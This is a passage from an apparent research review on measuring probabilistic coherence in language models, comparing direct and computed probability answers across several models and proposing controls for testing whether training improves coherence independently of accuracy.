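If the residual |A − D| is 1, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong by 0.5 or more. Even if the errors in A and D were independent, normally distributed and equally large, the rank correlation between the residual and the error in A would be about 0.37, only slightly below the figure for Haiku.

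Differences in difficulty can also increase the correlation between residuals and errors. Items that stated every number had average errors of about 0.1 and small residuals, while items that used words such as "usually" had average errors of about 0.7 and larger residuals. Pooling the two groups produces a correlation even if residuals do not predict errors within either one. On the verbal items, the error also partly measures whether the number the model assigns to "usually" matches the hidden number, which has little to do with its ability to reason about probabilities.

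A large residual therefore indicates that something is wrong, but not which answer to change. Potash tested replacing the direct answer with the computed probability, which makes the model's answers satisfy the rule exactly. The computed probability was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. The table shows the average error in log-odds for each.

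| Model | Direct answer | Computed from other answers | Computed answer closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% |

For four of the seven models, the replacement would remove all the measured incoherence but make the answers less accurate. This doesn't contradict the dominance theorem, which guarantees an improvement only for a particular adjustment of all the answers together.

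The effect was larger when the residual was above 0.5. In those cases, the computed probability was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. DeepSeek's errors in those cases came mainly from the probabilities it gave for the unstated fact, such as which sources are careful.

The table also shows that equally coherent models can differ in accuracy. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but Gemini's direct answers were wrong by 0.73 on average and GLM's by 0.41.

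### Designing a test that isolates coherence

Two sets of answers can be equally accurate but differ in coherence, because coherence depends on whether the errors within a set match. Suppose the true probability is 0.5. A model that gives 0.574 directly but implies 0.426 through its other answers has errors of +0.3 and −0.3 in log-odds, so its residual is 0.6. If both figures were 0.574, the errors would be just as large, but the residual would be zero. If a model becomes more coherent but no more accurate, its errors have therefore become more alike.

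With known true probabilities, researchers can measure this agreement. The residual is the difference between the two errors, so

agreement = 1 − (mean squared residual) / (sum of the two mean squared errors)

equals 1 if the answers are coherent, 0 if the errors are unrelated, and less than 0 if they tend to point in opposite directions. In this invented example, the residual shrinks by the same amount in both cases after training, but for different reasons.

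| | Mean squared error of each estimate | Mean squared residual | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| After training, if only accuracy improves | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| After training, if only coherence improves | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

A test of one kind of training would need several controls.

- **Same model.** It should compare versions of one model saved immediately before and after a single training stage. Both versions need the same prompts and the same allowance for written reasoning, since a reasoning-trained model may otherwise gain simply by writing more.
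- **Matched accuracy.** It should compare questions on which the two versions are about equally wrong, both in their direct answers and in the answers used for the computation. Researchers could match the questions using one wording and measure coherence with others. Otherwise, an answer that happened to land near the truth would affect both the matching and the result.
- **Uncertain questions.** The true probabilities should lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so that growing confidence does not hide incoherence.
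- **Several wordings.** Training can make answers less variable, which shrinks the residual even if the persistent disagreements remain. Asking each question in at least three wordings separates the two.

The test would also need more questions than existing studies have used. Potash used 57 questions in three wordings, which left wide intervals for the persistent residual. Halving the width of those intervals would take about four times as many questions. He released almost 3,200, and running 1,590 prompts cost between about $1 and $70 per model, so neither the number of questions nor the cost is a serious obstacle.

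### The closest existing studies

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. The reward combined correctness with a Brier-type score for the model's stated confidence. After training, the model improved greatly on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, which Andrews cites as evidence that training can reduce arbitrage violations without targeting consistency.

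But the model's accuracy and calibration improved too, so the study can't show whether coherence improved separately. The logarithmic market score also penalizes gaps more heavily near 0 and 1, so a model that became less confident could improve its score even if the gaps between its answers stayed the same size.

Kim and colleagues came closer to holding accuracy constant, because their training substantially reduced drift over repeated answers but barely changed Llama's accuracy. This is good evidence that coherence can improve without accuracy improving. However, the training targeted the property that the test measured, so the result does not show whether scale, preference tuning or ordinary reasoning training has a similar effect.

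Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, matched accuracy more strictly, but studied factual answers instead of probabilities. They selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In a larger experiment, they ranked facts the model always got right by how often it answered related questions correctly. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the top 35% of these facts and 28.8% for the bottom 35%.

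The experiment shows that questions answered with identical accuracy can differ in how accurately models answer related questions. However, the ranking is based on this second kind of accuracy, so it does not separate coherence from accuracy in the sense needed here. A model whose related answers were consistent with each other but all wrong would get a low score.

The studies by Potash and by Li and colleagues include most of the other controls, but neither compares a model before and after training. Potash used known true probabilities, uncertain questions and several wordings. Li and colleagues matched the systems' confidence and measured random variation, but had no paraphrase control. Chandak and colleagues have released their trained model, and its starting point, Qwen3-8B, is also openly available, so researchers could run Potash's items on both.
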